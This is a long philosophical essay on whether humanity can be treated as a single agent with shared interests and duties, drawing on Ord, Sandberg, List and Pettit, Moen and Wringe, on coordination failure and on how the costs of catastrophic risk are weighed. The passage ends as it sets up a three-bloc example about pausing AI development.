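# Can humanity be treated as a single agent? Collective interests, coordination failure and concentrated power in catastrophic risk

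## What does it mean to say that humanity acts or has interests?

Writers on catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on a global scale, often speak of humanity as if it were one decision-maker. They call it reckless or short-sighted, or say that it is gambling with its future and ought to grow up. These words normally describe individuals. Whether they fit eight billion people under about two hundred governments is partly a philosophical question about what an agent is and what it takes to have interests. It is also a question for economists and political scientists, who study why large groups so often fail to do what would benefit their members. The answer affects whether people look for ways to make humanity wiser, as they might with a single imprudent agent, or focus on the incentives of the rivals within it.

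The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord writes in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity "lacks the maturity, coordination and foresight" to avoid mistakes it could never recover from, and that its survival is "a choice humanity will make". Anders Sandberg's *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks* (2025) starts from a passage in which Ord proposes treating humanity "as a group agent" made up of everyone who has ever lived or ever will. A group agent is a group organised so that it can form its own beliefs and goals and act on them fairly consistently, as a company or a court can. Yet in *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, Ord concedes that humanity "is not a coherent agent". People disagree deeply about what to do, compete constantly, and struggle to act together even when they plainly must. Ord still asks readers to take humanity's perspective.

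Ord considers humanity as a whole because he is concerned with existential risk, which he defines as risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest example. In a 2019 talk in London, Ord described two others: "a world in ruins", where civilisation has collapsed and the environment is too damaged for the survivors ever to rebuild it, and "a world in chains", where a totalitarian regime controls the whole planet indefinitely. Even enormous disasters can fall short of this definition. The second chapter of *The Precipice* puts the Black Death's toll at between a fifth and a half of Europe's people, but European civilisation survived. Catastrophic risk is a wider class that includes global harm whether or not humanity could recover from it. The 1918 influenza, which reached six continents and killed tens of millions, was a global catastrophe but nowhere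 near an existential one.

Economists can write the difference down. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, did so in a lecture at the University of Tasmania, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), using a standard measure of social welfare:

W = E ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt

Here c_t is consumption at time t, and u(c_t) is the well-being people get from it. The discount rate ρ is the yearly percentage by which a decision-maker reduces the weight of future gains and losses, and E is the average over possible futures, weighted by their probability. S_t equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. A depression or a pandemic lowers consumption for some years before it recovers. Extinction sets S_t to 0 permanently, so the well-being of all later years drops out of the sum. The formula suits a world in chains less well, because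 people survive there and S_t stays at 1. Leigh allows that a catastrophe short of extinction could belong in the same category if it permanently prevents recovery.

### Why take humanity's point of view?

Ord starts from how far the effects of human action now reach. Ethics usually begins with what one person should do. Sometimes people ask what a society or a country owes, and in recent centuries they have begun to ask how the whole world should respond to a shared problem. He thinks ethics widened in this way as circumstances changed, since before civilisation it would rarely have made sense to think about responsibilities beyond one's immediate ties. Nuclear weapons then put at risk everyone who could come later and whatever earlier generations had built. So he adds a viewpoint that includes the hundred billion people who came before, the nearly eight billion alive when he wrote, and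 the generations still to come.

Ord (2020), in *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves…*, thinks that looking at humanity over the lifespan of a species reveals faults that are hard to find in any individual's conduct. A typical species lasts about a million years. If that span were one eighty-year life, *Homo sapiens*, at 200,000 years, would be sixteen. Ord points out that a four-year election cycle would then pass in a few hours, and a visionary who thinks three elections ahead would be planning only half a day ahead. He calls humanity's imprudence and impatience civilisational vices. He leaves open whether these vices matter morally in themselves or serve, in words that Sandberg quotes, "simply as a useful way of diagnosing" weaknesses and suggesting remedies.

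Ord rejects the objection that humanity is too divided to have a point of view. He argues that all collective agents are divided, and that this "doesn't stop us from referring to a company's interests or a country's priorities". In the book's second chapter, he adds that individuals have inner conflicts too, and that people who follow business or foreign affairs understand events better when they treat firms and states as agents.

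The comparison shows that disagreement alone does not prevent us from saying that humanity has interests, but it gives weaker support for saying that humanity acts. A company has a board that can settle disputes and money to carry out its decisions, whereas Ord observes that no effective global institution exists to manage existential risk. He also limits his proposal, writing that most moral questions arise for individuals or for groups much smaller than humanity. He adds that even on the largest questions, it is sometimes more important to look at how humanity is divided and who holds how much power and responsibility.

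### Three claims in one

Sentences about humanity's choices and interests conflate three claims that can be true or false independently. The descriptive claim is that humanity is an agent that forms aims and acts on them. The evaluative claim is that humanity has a common long-term interest, so that some futures are better for it than others. The heuristic claim is that it is useful to reason as if humanity were one agent, whether or not it is one.

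Having interests is different from being able to act. A newborn baby has interests but no plans, and a company can act decisively while its owners and workers want opposite things. Evidence that humanity cannot act therefore does not settle whether it has a common interest. If it does have one, that does not guarantee that anyone pursues it.

Ord's own account of the Cuban Missile Crisis is hard to reconcile with the descriptive claim. He writes that nuclear war is "in no one's interest". On 27 October 1962 an American warship was dropping depth charges around the Soviet submarine B-59, whose crew had lost radio contact and did not know whether war had begun. The captain ordered his men to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer, who held the other half of the firing key, agreed. On any of the other three submarines in the flotilla, their agreement would have been enough to fire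 it. But B-59 happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, and he refused. That same day a Soviet general in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance plane against Khrushchev's explicit orders. It is hard to find a decision by humanity in these events. Even the Soviet Union, which had a government and a chain of command, only partly controlled its own actions.

The heuristic claim can still be true despite all this. Philosophers in a project on group minds, listed in the European Union's research database CORDIS, set out to establish when a group literally has beliefs and desires, when saying so is only a dramatic metaphor, and why the metaphor can be useful even then. A worked example, which requires two terms from economics, shows one such use.

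A public good is something that nobody can stop others from enjoying, and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Ord gives the example of clean air; street lighting is another. A global public good benefits every country, including those that didn't help pay for it. Public goods encourage free riding, which means enjoying the good while others pay for it.

Suppose a worldwide network of laboratories for detecting new diseases would cost £10 billion and prevent £40 billion in expected losses. A single agent who paid all the costs and received all the benefits would build it. But each government might count only the benefit to its own citizens. Ord puts a country's share of the benefit from global protection at roughly its share of world population.

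| Country | Share of the benefit | Gain from the network | Gain minus cost if it pays alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1/100 | £0.4 billion | −£9.6 billion |
| Russia | 1/50 | £0.8 billion | −£9.2 billion |
| United States | 1/20 | £2 billion | −£8 billion |
| China | 1/5 | £8 billion | −£2 billion |

No government builds the network alone, and each has a reason to wait for another to do it. The single agent in the calculation does not exist, but asking what it would do shows that the network is worth building and that the world loses £30 billion by going without it. It also suggests a remedy, which is for every country to pay in proportion to its benefit. Britain would then spend £0.1 billion and gain £0.4 billion, and all the other countries would come out ahead at the same rate. But the exercise gives Britain no reason to pay before the others have agreed, because £0.1 billion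 would build nothing on its own.

Leigh's welfare formula rests on the same device. It gives a whole society one scale of value, though no society sets out to maximise it. Both calculations also depend partly on the evaluative claim. Adding up benefits across countries assumes that a loss avoided in one place counts the same as a loss avoided in another, and that it is clear whose losses to include.

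### Which humanity?

That last assumption is less certain than it looks, because writers use "humanity" to mean several things. In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns sets out the rival meanings and tests them against imagined futures. In the dictionary sense, humanity is all living human beings. For biologists, it is the species, which survives until its last member dies. Ord's group agent spans all generations, including the dead and the unborn. Another sense covers what people have built and can do together: their knowledge, arts and institutions, and the ties between generations that sustain these.

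Finneron-Burns thinks that many philosophers slide towards this last sense and treat humanity as "some corporate entity, independent of its constituent parts". Part of her evidence is a thought experiment by Johann Frick, in which people continue to exist but each generation starts from scratch, without knowing that any earlier one existed. Frick judges that the species survives but much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. What is missing fits Sandberg's definition of civilisation as a social structure that holds together for a very long time and whose members coordinate closely, even across distance or generations. He accepts that one can dispute whether the world as a whole is coordinated enough to qualify yet.

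Humanity's interests depend on what "humanity" means. If it means everyone now alive, a disaster three centuries away barely affects its interests, except so far as living people care about their descendants. If it means all generations, the same disaster could be the worst event in its history, and heavy sacrifices today might serve its interests at the expense of the people who make them. The difference between the two is sometimes smaller. Leigh cites calculations by the economist Charles Jones on the danger from advanced artificial intelligence, some of which justify spending 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing it even if future generations are given no weight.

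The biological sense gives odder results. Finneron-Burns imagines a case in which only one man and one woman are left, able to feed themselves and have children but not to rebuild the population. She also imagines a virus that removes everyone's ability to reason, and a world in which every life is wretched. *Homo sapiens* survives in all three cases, so humanity's interest in survival, in the biological sense, is satisfied. Few people who worry about extinction would accept that. Identifying humanity with its abilities and achievements avoids this result, but it implies that humanity would continue with no human beings in it if people copied their minds into machines that went on reasoning, making art and flourishing.

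| Imagined future | Does the species survive? | Do human abilities, culture and flourishing survive? | Does humanity survive, for Finneron-Burns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One man and one woman remain | Yes | No | No |
| A virus destroys the power to reason | Yes | No | No |
| Every life is wretched | Yes | No, since nobody flourishes | No |
| Machines carry copied minds and no humans remain | No | Yes | No |

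Philosophers disagree about the last row. Nick Bostrom, who developed the concept of existential risk, defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, and Ord writes that any new kinds of moral agents that humans bring into being should count as part of it. On those definitions, the machine future need not be a loss. Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. She draws on Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us. Which beings make the discoveries may not matter from the cosmic point of view, but people feel a kinship with their own kind. That kinship explains the attachment to human beings but doesn't show that everyone ought to share it. Still, her cases make it hard to treat the content of humanity's interest as obvious.

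They also help explain why sentences about humanity's conduct can mislead. In "humanity is gambling with its future", the gamblers are people now alive, and perhaps only a small number of them. Unlike ordinary gamblers, they are staking something that is not theirs alone, because the future belongs to all generations.

### Two explanations of self-made danger

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the actor, such as the sleep neighbours lose to a late party. Ord points out that Britain would suffer only about 1 per cent of the worldwide damage from an existential risk that its own policies created. The incentives that lead countries to provide too little protection therefore also lead them to create too much risk.

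One explanation of why humanity endangers itself is that people fail to coordinate. In a collective action problem, each party does what is best for itself, and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The unbuilt disease network is an example. Nobody wants the bad outcome, and every government would gain from an agreement that bound them all.

The other explanation is concentrated private gain. Leigh notes that firms and states capture much of the benefit of a risky new technology but bear only a fraction of the possible loss. The gamble may therefore be good for some of them even when it is terrible for the world. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who criticize mainstream existential risk research, complain that the field "often speaks of humanity as a whole" while its outlook matches the interests of elites who add to the danger.

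A lake might have no fish left because fifty families overfished it, each afraid that the others would take whatever it didn't catch. Or a factory upstream might have poisoned the water by dumping waste for profit. The families would have voted for an enforced quota, while the factory's owner would have voted against a ban on dumping and might have paid a lobbyist to stop it.

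## Is humanity a group agent?

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give the most influential account of group agency in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. On their account, any agent must have representations, which depict how the world is, and motivations, which specify how it would have the world be, and must be able to act on the two together. A dog that smells food behind a door and scratches to get in meets these conditions. So does a company if its reports describe the market, its plans set targets and its staff carry out the plans.

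An agent must also be fairly consistent. In *Eliminating Group Agency*, a critique of List and Pettit, Lars Moen (2021) explains what they require of a group. Its attitudes must be consistent with each other and fit the evidence, and some member must be able to act on them in the group's name. No person meets these standards perfectly, and a group does not have to either. The test is whether observers can best explain and predict the group's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals of its own. This definition does not depend on what an agent is made of, so it does not rule out one composed of eight billion people.

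Pettit distinguishes group agency from two looser ways in which people can be connected. In the first, many separate actions have one combined effect. Global warming, for example, results from billions of decisions about driving, heating and farming, though nobody set out to cause it. In the second, many people perform one action together, as when passengers get off a stalled bus and push it, but they share that aim only briefly. A group agent, such as the bus company, is a single agent made up of many people. If the road floods or half its drivers fall ill, the company keeps its aims and looks for another way to pursue them.

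In *Five elements of group agency* (2025), Pettit lists what a group needs to be an agent. It must act flexibly in pursuit of its goals across varied situations. Its members must go along with this intentionally, though not always voluntarily. They must follow either an authorised spokesperson or a common voice that they construct by some procedure. A group organised in this way can make commitments and honour them.

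Humanity does badly on this list. No person or office can make a promise on behalf of everyone alive. The Secretary-General of the United Nations speaks for an organisation of governments and cannot commit even those governments to anything. Much of what writers describe as humanity's conduct is the combined effect of many people's actions. Governments that sign a treaty are more like the passengers pushing the bus, since they act together for an agreed purpose. Some treaties create organisations with staff, budgets and voting rules, and these may themselves be group agents, but each has a narrow remit.

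### Three voters and a dangerous technology

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) shows why humanity could not, in general, become a group agent just by having everyone vote on every important question and treating the majority's answers as its beliefs and goals.

Suppose a commission of three must decide whether to ban a new technology. The engineer thinks it is dangerous and that the commission should therefore ban it. The economist agrees that it is dangerous but thinks the benefits outweigh the danger. The lawyer thinks it is safe but would ban it if it were dangerous.

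| Member | The technology is dangerous | If it is dangerous, we should ban it | We should ban it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Economist | Yes | No | No |
| Lawyer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent, but the commission votes two to one that the technology is dangerous, that it should ban the technology if it is dangerous, and that it should not ban it. This is called the discursive dilemma, and the commission must either contradict itself by following the majority on every question or overrule the majority on at least one question to stay consistent.

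Legal scholars, among them Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, first noticed the problem in courts. A majority of three judges can find that a contract was valid, and a majority can find that the defendant broke it, yet a majority can also find that the defendant is not liable. List and Pettit give a starker example. Three workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Two of them think the danger is serious, two think the guard would work and two think they can bear the loss of pay. Each point has majority support, but each worker rejects a different one, so all three vote against buying the guard.

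A group can also run into the dilemma over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it votes on whether to cut other spending. If the majority opposes those cuts, the party may have to go back on something it has already announced. Governments that negotiate one treaty at a time, with a different coalition behind each, can face the same problem.

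### The impossibility theorem

Other voting rules do not solve the problem. List and Pettit considered every procedure that takes members' judgements on a set of connected statements and returns a judgement for the group. They imposed three conditions on it:

- Universal domain: the procedure works for any combination of views, provided that each member's own views are rational.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which views.
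- Systematicity: the group's answer on each statement depends only on the members' answers on that statement, and depends on them in the same way for every statement.

The group's judgements must also be rational. For every statement, the group must accept either it or its negation (completeness), but never both (consistency). It must also accept whatever follows from what it has already accepted (deductive closure). List and Pettit proved that no procedure can satisfy all these requirements once the agenda contains two independent statements, as well as the claim that both are true and the denial of that claim. The result is related to Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining preferences.

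The proof uses a group of three members and two statements, "the technology is dangerous" and "governments could enforce a ban". One member accepts both statements, one accepts only the first, and one accepts only the second. Each statement then has two supporters, and so does the claim that they are not both true. Anonymity means that only the number of supporters can count, and systematicity means that the same number must have the same effect on every statement. So the group must accept all three claims or none.

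If the group accepts all three claims, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it has not accepted "not both", so completeness requires it to accept "both". But "both" implies that the technology is dangerous, which the group has not accepted. The same argument applies to a larger group with an odd number of members if we add people in pairs, one who accepts both statements and one who rejects both, since each pair adds one supporter to each of the three claims. If the number is even, the members can split equally between "both" and "not both", and the group would have to accept both of these claims or neither.

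The theorem applies to a committee of two as well as to eight billion people, so it cannot show that humanity in particular is unable to be an agent. Courts and companies face the same constraint and mostly cope. But a group can't become an agent just by counting its members' opinions even-handedly. It needs some other arrangement, and its members have to put up with the results.

### The ways out, and which of them the world has

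List and Pettit ask what happens if a group gives up each requirement in turn.

| What the group gives up | How it then decides | What it needs | What the world has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Members talk until their views line up, then vote | A common forum and views that converge | Forums, but little convergence |
| Anonymity | A leader or small body settles the matter | An authority that the others accept | The UN Security Council, which often reaches no decision |
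| Systematicity | Members vote on the premises and accept what follows | Agreed premises and power to impose unwelcome conclusions | Courts with limited jurisdiction |
| Completeness | The group adopts only what nearly everyone accepts | Tolerance of unanswered questions | Treaties and consensus rules |

Convergence helps if an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. Majority voting then gives the group the views of the person in the middle, which are consistent. The commission cannot form such a line, because each member is alone on one question and would have to stand at one of the line's two ends. If the engineer persuaded the lawyer that the technology was dangerous, the lawyer would favour a ban and the contradiction would disappear. But *Accounting for groups* (Alexander and Morley, 2021) quotes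 List and Pettit's own doubt that views will reliably line up even on an ideal expert panel with no conflicts of interest, and there is less reason to expect it of two hundred governments.

Companies solve the problem by giving authority to directors, whom shareholders can remove. Among states, the nearest equivalent is the UN Security Council. Its decisions bind all UN members, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. List and Pettit cite it as a body that often avoids forming a judgement. This arrangement therefore gives up equality among member states without producing a settled view.

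In their book, List and Pettit prefer to give up systematicity. One way is to vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them. The commission would then ban the technology against the wishes of two of its three members. People would have to agree on which questions are the premises, which they may not do. A government that is sure a ban would ruin its economy may reason backwards and conclude that the danger cannot be so great. The method also requires a body that can impose conclusions most members reject. Judges at the International Court of Justice reason from findings to verdicts in a roughly similar way, but they can decide disputes only between states that have accepted the court's jurisdiction.

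The world mostly relies on near-unanimity. A group that votes on k connected questions will never contradict itself if it adopts only what more than (k − 1)/k of its members support. For the commission's three questions, that means more than two-thirds, and no answer has more than two of the three votes, so the commission would adopt nothing. On ten connected questions, the 193 members of the United Nations would need 174 votes for each answer. List and Pettit warn that a group that needs this much agreement will usually be in "a state of suspended animation". If the question is whether to stop something already under way, a group that has no view in effect lets it continue.

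List and Pettit mention two further ways out, which they think no group could use to guide its actions. A group could accept contradictions, or accept premises and refuse to draw the conclusion. Governments come close to the second when they agree on a limit to global warming but not on the emissions cuts needed to stay within it.

Humanity therefore fails List and Pettit's test because it has no standing procedure for turning its members' views into a verdict, and nobody would have the power to act on such a verdict. Its size and internal disagreements are not the reason it fails.

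### Is civilisation becoming an agent?

Sandberg thinks humanity already shows some collective agency. In his view, a collective agent can form without explicit agreement. If agreement were necessary, human civilisation could presumably never become one, because people have no choice about taking part in it. His main example is the spread of environmental concern. Scientists noticed certain risks, activists and intellectuals brought them to the public, and governments and international organisations debated them and responded with laws, treaties and projects. Sandberg sees this as civilisation pooling its members' understanding and using it to guide their actions. By contrast, a market may make people richer, but the traders do not aim at general prosperity, and no one in the process reflects on where it is heading.

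An old objection is that humanity has no choices to make. Sandberg quotes Winwood Reade, a Victorian writer who thought that man was free as an individual but, as a species, "the offspring of necessity". The modern version compares humanity to a gas. The molecules collide in complicated ways, but the collisions average out into a pressure and a temperature that follow simple laws. If human choices average out in the same way, history follows laws of economics or ecology whatever anyone intends, and it makes no sense to praise or blame humanity for the result.

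Sandberg answers with the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that ideas change societies and nobody can predict an idea before someone has it. Small events also do not always average out. An earthquake can begin when one crystal grain slips under strain and moves its neighbours. In 1944, the people who happened to attend the Bretton Woods conference set up the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank and made the dollar the world's reserve currency.

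A critic could make the opposite objection, that history is just unpredictable individual actions, with too little order for anything in it to count as a reason. Sandberg replies that institutions provide that order. Large ones can coordinate action on the scale of a civilisation, as the Catholic Church did in medieval Europe.

These replies answer the claim that humanity could not be an agent because its course is fixed, but they do not show that it is one. Unpredictability does not make something an agent, since the size of an earthquake is also unpredictable. Bretton Woods is evidence that a few people can redirect the world economy, not that humanity can redirect itself. The medieval Church may well have been a group agent, but it was a single organisation led by a pope, which humanity is not.

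Sandberg concedes much of this when he turns to autonomy, by which he means an agent's control of its actions through rational reflection and its own choices. He calls humanity's present capacity for autonomy "questionable". Humanity's institutions make reflection possible but cannot control what it does, because states are in what Bostrom calls a semi-anarchic condition, without a strong authority above them. Sandberg still sees signs of progress in the International Court of Justice, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He concludes that humanity "may be slowly gaining autonomy as a group agent", and that it has far more than it had a few centuries ago.

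He does not think this requires a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making body at the top, since a person can be autonomous despite conflicting impulses. He also suggests that AI might improve human coordination enough to make humanity autonomous, in which case AI would be part of the agent.

Sandberg gives good reasons to think that global coordination comes in degrees and has grown, but it is less clear that the agent emerging from it is humanity. Each treaty on his list deals with one subject, and cooperating over the ozone layer did not give governments a way to decide about pandemics or nuclear weapons. Pettit requires an agent to be flexible across situations. Someone who could decide to give up smoking but could decide nothing else would be a strange sort of agent, and humanity's autonomy is limited in roughly the same way.

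### Are there any group agents at all?

Ord defended humanity's perspective by comparing humanity with companies and countries, which people readily treat as agents despite their internal divisions. But Moen thinks companies, parties and committees are not agents in their own right either, and that social scientists should explain what these groups do by looking at their members. Philosophers call this position eliminativism about group agency.

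List and Pettit base their case for group agents on the ways a group can resolve the discursive dilemma. The commission bans the technology if it votes on the premises but allows it if it votes on the conclusion, even though its three members' opinions don't change. So knowing the members' views isn't enough to work out the commission's view, and List and Pettit conclude that the commission has, in a sense, a mind of its own.

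Moen replies that the members know the procedure and can vote accordingly. The economist believes that the technology is dangerous but does not want a ban. Since the votes on the premises decide the outcome, he can vote that the technology is safe. The lawyer sincerely believes that it is safe, so together they form a majority and no ban follows. They get the same result as they would have by voting on the conclusion.

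To show that this does not depend on one voting rule, Moen considers a committee deciding whether to give a junior academic tenure. The candidate has to be both a good researcher and a good teacher, and the members' sincere opinions produce a discursive dilemma. The committee can vote on the premises, vote on the conclusion, or adopt the consistent position closest to the members' votes. Under all three procedures, the candidate fails if the members care most about the outcome and succeeds if they care most about getting the premises right. Because the members' priorities determine the result, Moen sees no need to mention a group mind.

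Strategic voting can also lead a group to endorse a plainly false claim. Moen imagines a political party whose three members all believe that greenhouse gases cause global warming. Two of them oppose cutting emissions and know that the party will decide by its votes on the premises, so they vote against the statement that emissions cause warming. The party now officially denies something that every member believes. An observer who treated the party as a rational agent would look for misleading evidence or missing information and find neither, because only the members' motives explain the error.

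Much of this depends on how people vote. Moen assumes that members know roughly how the others will vote and care more about some questions than others. He accepts that if they preferred to vote honestly on everything, the procedure would determine the result and it would make sense to treat the group as an agent. List and Pettit suggest building a culture in which colleagues approve of honest voting. Moen doubts that this would work, because a majority that gets what it wants has little reason to disapprove of the votes that produced it. This is partly an empirical question, and he may be right about party meetings but wrong about some panels of judges.

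Alexander and Morley studied how a powerful international regulatory board reaches its judgements, and found that it could break each of List and Pettit's conditions in ways they could explain by looking at individual members. They grant that irreducible group agents are possible, but put the burden of proof on those who claim that real organisations are examples. *Explaining collective agency* (2025) takes a position in between. It argues that collective agents exist, but that an interpreter can understand them accurately only by studying their members' intentions.

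Stephanie Collins argues in *Decision-making procedures explain group agency* (2025) that a group is an agent when its members share a group-level procedure for making decisions and operate it rationally. On this account, a nation state can qualify, and so can a few friends who go snowboarding together, but humanity as it stands does not.

Humanity is not a group agent in its own right on either side of this dispute. If Moen is right, nothing is, and if List and Pettit or Collins are right, group agents exist but humanity lacks the organisation needed to be one. Moen's argument is a bigger problem for Ord's comparison. Ord could answer that talk of a company's interests is useful even if it is only shorthand. But in Moen's example, it is a mistake to ask why the party was so ignorant about the climate, and asking why humanity is so imprudent could be the same mistake.

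### Can humanity have duties if it is not an agent?

Saying that humanity ought to protect its future seems to assign a duty to something that cannot carry it out. Bill Wringe's *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* (2010) considers the argument that only agents can have moral obligations, so humanity has none because it is not an agent. Wringe resists this argument for a practical reason. If everyone has a right to enough food, someone must have a duty to see that they get it, but it may be impossible to name a particular person or state that does. He suggests that in such cases the duty falls on everyone together, as a last resort.

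One argument for the objection is that "ought" implies "can", so nobody is obliged to do the impossible. Wringe answers that a potential agent may count as able to do what it could do once organised. Similarly, a borrower with no cash in hand still has to repay a loan if she can get the money from the bank. The world's people have no common decision procedure now, but a sceptic would have to show that they could never set one up. They also don't need to be an agent already to become one, just as individuals can found a company without the company taking part.

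Another argument is that a claim about duty must have an addressee who can understand it and deliberate about it. Wringe agrees, but he denies that the addressee must be the one who has the duty. For example, the claim that small children at a theatre must not make a lot of noise is addressed to their parents. The parents then have to keep the children quiet, which is different from keeping quiet themselves.

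Wringe's political example is Germany in 1945. One might think that the German people had a duty to hold members of the Nazi regime legally liable for their crimes. No individual could do that alone, and after the Allied victory no German collective agent existed that could do it for them. On his account, the duty fell on the people collectively and gave individuals a different duty, to help create a state with a just legal system that could bring the cases.

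Both replies refute the claim that a duty without an existing agent makes no sense. They leave open whether humanity has any such duties and whether it is able to fulfil them.

### What people can do together

The philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith has developed the argument from ability further than most. In *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions* (2012), she asks how to tell what a collective can do and how its obligations pass to its members. She later argued that the ability relevant to duty means being able to try and being reasonably likely to succeed, and she holds that only agents have it. In one of her examples, the soldiers of the German army in 1940 could not have launched a coup against Hitler because they had good reason to distrust one another and no effective means of coordinating.

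Wringe (2018), in *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'*, accepts for the sake of argument that humanity is not a collective agent, but he argues that several people can be able to do something together without forming an agent. He imagines a boat taking on water close to land. The crew can bring it in if the only passengers left are non-swimmers, so everyone will live if the swimmers jump out, but there is no time to set up a decision procedure. If the swimmers stay aboard and the others drown, the swimmers cannot excuse themselves by saying that they were not a collective agent and so could not have saved anyone. Wringe thinks that soldiers could have stopped Hitler in this sense, had each of them tried in the right way. Fear and the risk of betrayal might still explain why they had no obligation to try.

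The philosopher Felix Pinkert adds the requirement that the people involved believe certain steps will bring about the result. Wringe objects that rescuers who save a drowning crew one person at a time may see only how to reach the next swimmer, and carry on in hope without believing that they can save everyone. He also thinks the requirement would make it too easy to escape a duty. If a way of dealing with climate change required sacrifices from everyone, a person could remove the obligation by persuading the others that it would never work.

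The boat is a good counterexample to the idea that only agents can do things in the sense that matters for duty. But it is a convenient case, because the swimmers can all see the danger, the shore and what each must do, and they can reach land easily. Governments that hold dangerous weapons are more like the soldiers of 1940. Everyone might be better off if all acted, but anyone who acts alone may be ruined.

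Anne Schwenkenbecher's objection fits this difference. Like Wringe, she accepts that people can hold duties together without being organised, but she does not extend this to humanity, because she thinks the world's people cannot coordinate well enough. She also thinks joint ability comes in degrees, so people who are very unlikely to bring about a result together may have no collective obligation to do so. Wringe thinks she is mistaken but sets the objection aside in his 2018 paper. It is probably the hardest objection for him to answer, because it depends on how well people can actually coordinate, which differs from one danger to another and can change. If ability comes in degrees, humanity might have been able to protect the ozone layer but still be unable, for now, to abolish nuclear weapons. New institutions could then give people duties they did not have before.

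In *Abilities and Obligations* (2023), Collins agrees with Wringe that groups can have abilities without being agents, but denies that large ones such as humanity or "carbon emitters" can have obligations. She notes that philosophers who attribute abilities to these groups almost always attribute obligations to them too. The concept of ability itself remains unsettled. Maike Albertzart points out that people often say we can end a pandemic or alleviate world poverty, yet philosophers have paid surprisingly little attention to what being able to do something jointly involves. Wringe has since returned to the subject in *What can we do? Collective ability, and co-agential capacity* (2026).

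In practice, the two sides give similar advice. Wringe thinks a collective duty gives individuals duties to organise. In earlier work, Collins defended collectivisation duties, her term for individuals' duties to form a group that can act. On either view, a minister may have reason to help build a body that could deal with a global danger.

The disagreement is clearer after something has gone wrong. Wringe (2025), in *Collective Regret and Collective Obligation without Collective Agents*, argues that people who could have helped to prevent a harm may rightly feel a kind of collective regret, even if no person or group was in a position to prevent it at the time, provided that they could have formed a group that was. He takes this as a sign that groups can have obligations without being agents. Someone who shares Collins's view could reply that each person regrets not having done more to organise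 the others, and that this explains the feeling without any further duty.

Wringe admits that his account does not settle how to divide a collective duty, so it will often be unclear which individuals must do what. He adds, though, that people in complicated situations regularly have to work out what their obligations are. Even if humanity has a duty to prevent its own extinction, neither a head of government nor a subsistence farmer can tell from that alone how much they have to do.

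## Is there a long-term interest that all of humanity shares?

Even if humanity cannot act as one agent, people might share an interest in its long-term future. Survival is the best candidate. A church that wants to pass on its faith, a nation that wants to stay independent and a composer who hopes orchestras will play her music in two hundred years will all fail if everyone dies. They can therefore agree that humanity should survive, even though their reasons differ.

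A few people may not share this interest. Someone who thinks that human life does more harm than good might welcome extinction, and someone who cares only about their own comfort has no stake in what happens after they die. But even a selfish person has reason to fear a catastrophe within their lifetime. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, estimate this risk for Americans. They use Ord's figures for the next hundred years, which are a 10 per cent risk from AI, 3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 5 per cent from full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is about 17 per cent over the century, or 1.85 per cent a decade. They assume that each would kill at least five billion of the world's nine billion people. The average American then has about a 1 per cent chance of dying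 in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Ord's figures are educated guesses, but even if they were ten times too high, the risk would still be comparable to that of dying in a car accident.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, estimates the value of avoiding a danger of this size. American regulators value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones then runs simulations that allow for uncertainty about the size of the risk and whether spending would reduce it. Even with no weight given to future generations, the best level of spending averages more than 8 per cent of GDP a year, although it is zero in some cases where the risk is low and spending does little good. People can therefore want more prevention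 than governments now fund, whether or not they care about their distant descendants.

### How much should the living give up?

That agreement breaks down when protecting the future requires living people to give up more than they gain from it. On a person-affecting view, the well-being of people who exist or will exist anyway matters, but whether additional people come to exist does not. Extinction is then terrible because of what it does to its victims, but the absence of later generations is no additional loss. Total utilitarians, who want to maximize the sum of well-being across all lives, consider that absence by far the greatest loss.

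One low estimate, which assumes that humanity never leaves Earth, is that 10¹⁶ more people could live. If each of those lives counts as much as a present one, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸, or 100 million lives. Bostrom drew this conclusion in 2013. Olle Häggström quotes the passage in *Full speed ahead!* as an example of reasoning he would not want politicians to take literally.

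A government that accepted this arithmetic could justify demanding extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. Shulman and Thornley think that voters would reject such a policy, and that democratic governments therefore cannot use the argument. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they expect to lower existential risk by almost as much. Better vaccines and safer laboratories, for example, protect present and future people alike. The two groups' interests diverge over refuges that would help civilisation recover from a collapse, because most of the benefit would go to people born later. Shulman and Thornley would have governments fund these only as far as the living are willing to pay, which is a workable compromise but leaves future people dependent on what the living choose to give them.

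### Three blocs and no majority

People alive today also disagree about which risks to take, and combining their preferences may produce no clear answer. Suppose three blocs of equal size must choose between a pause in AI development, a race under safety regulations, and a race without any.

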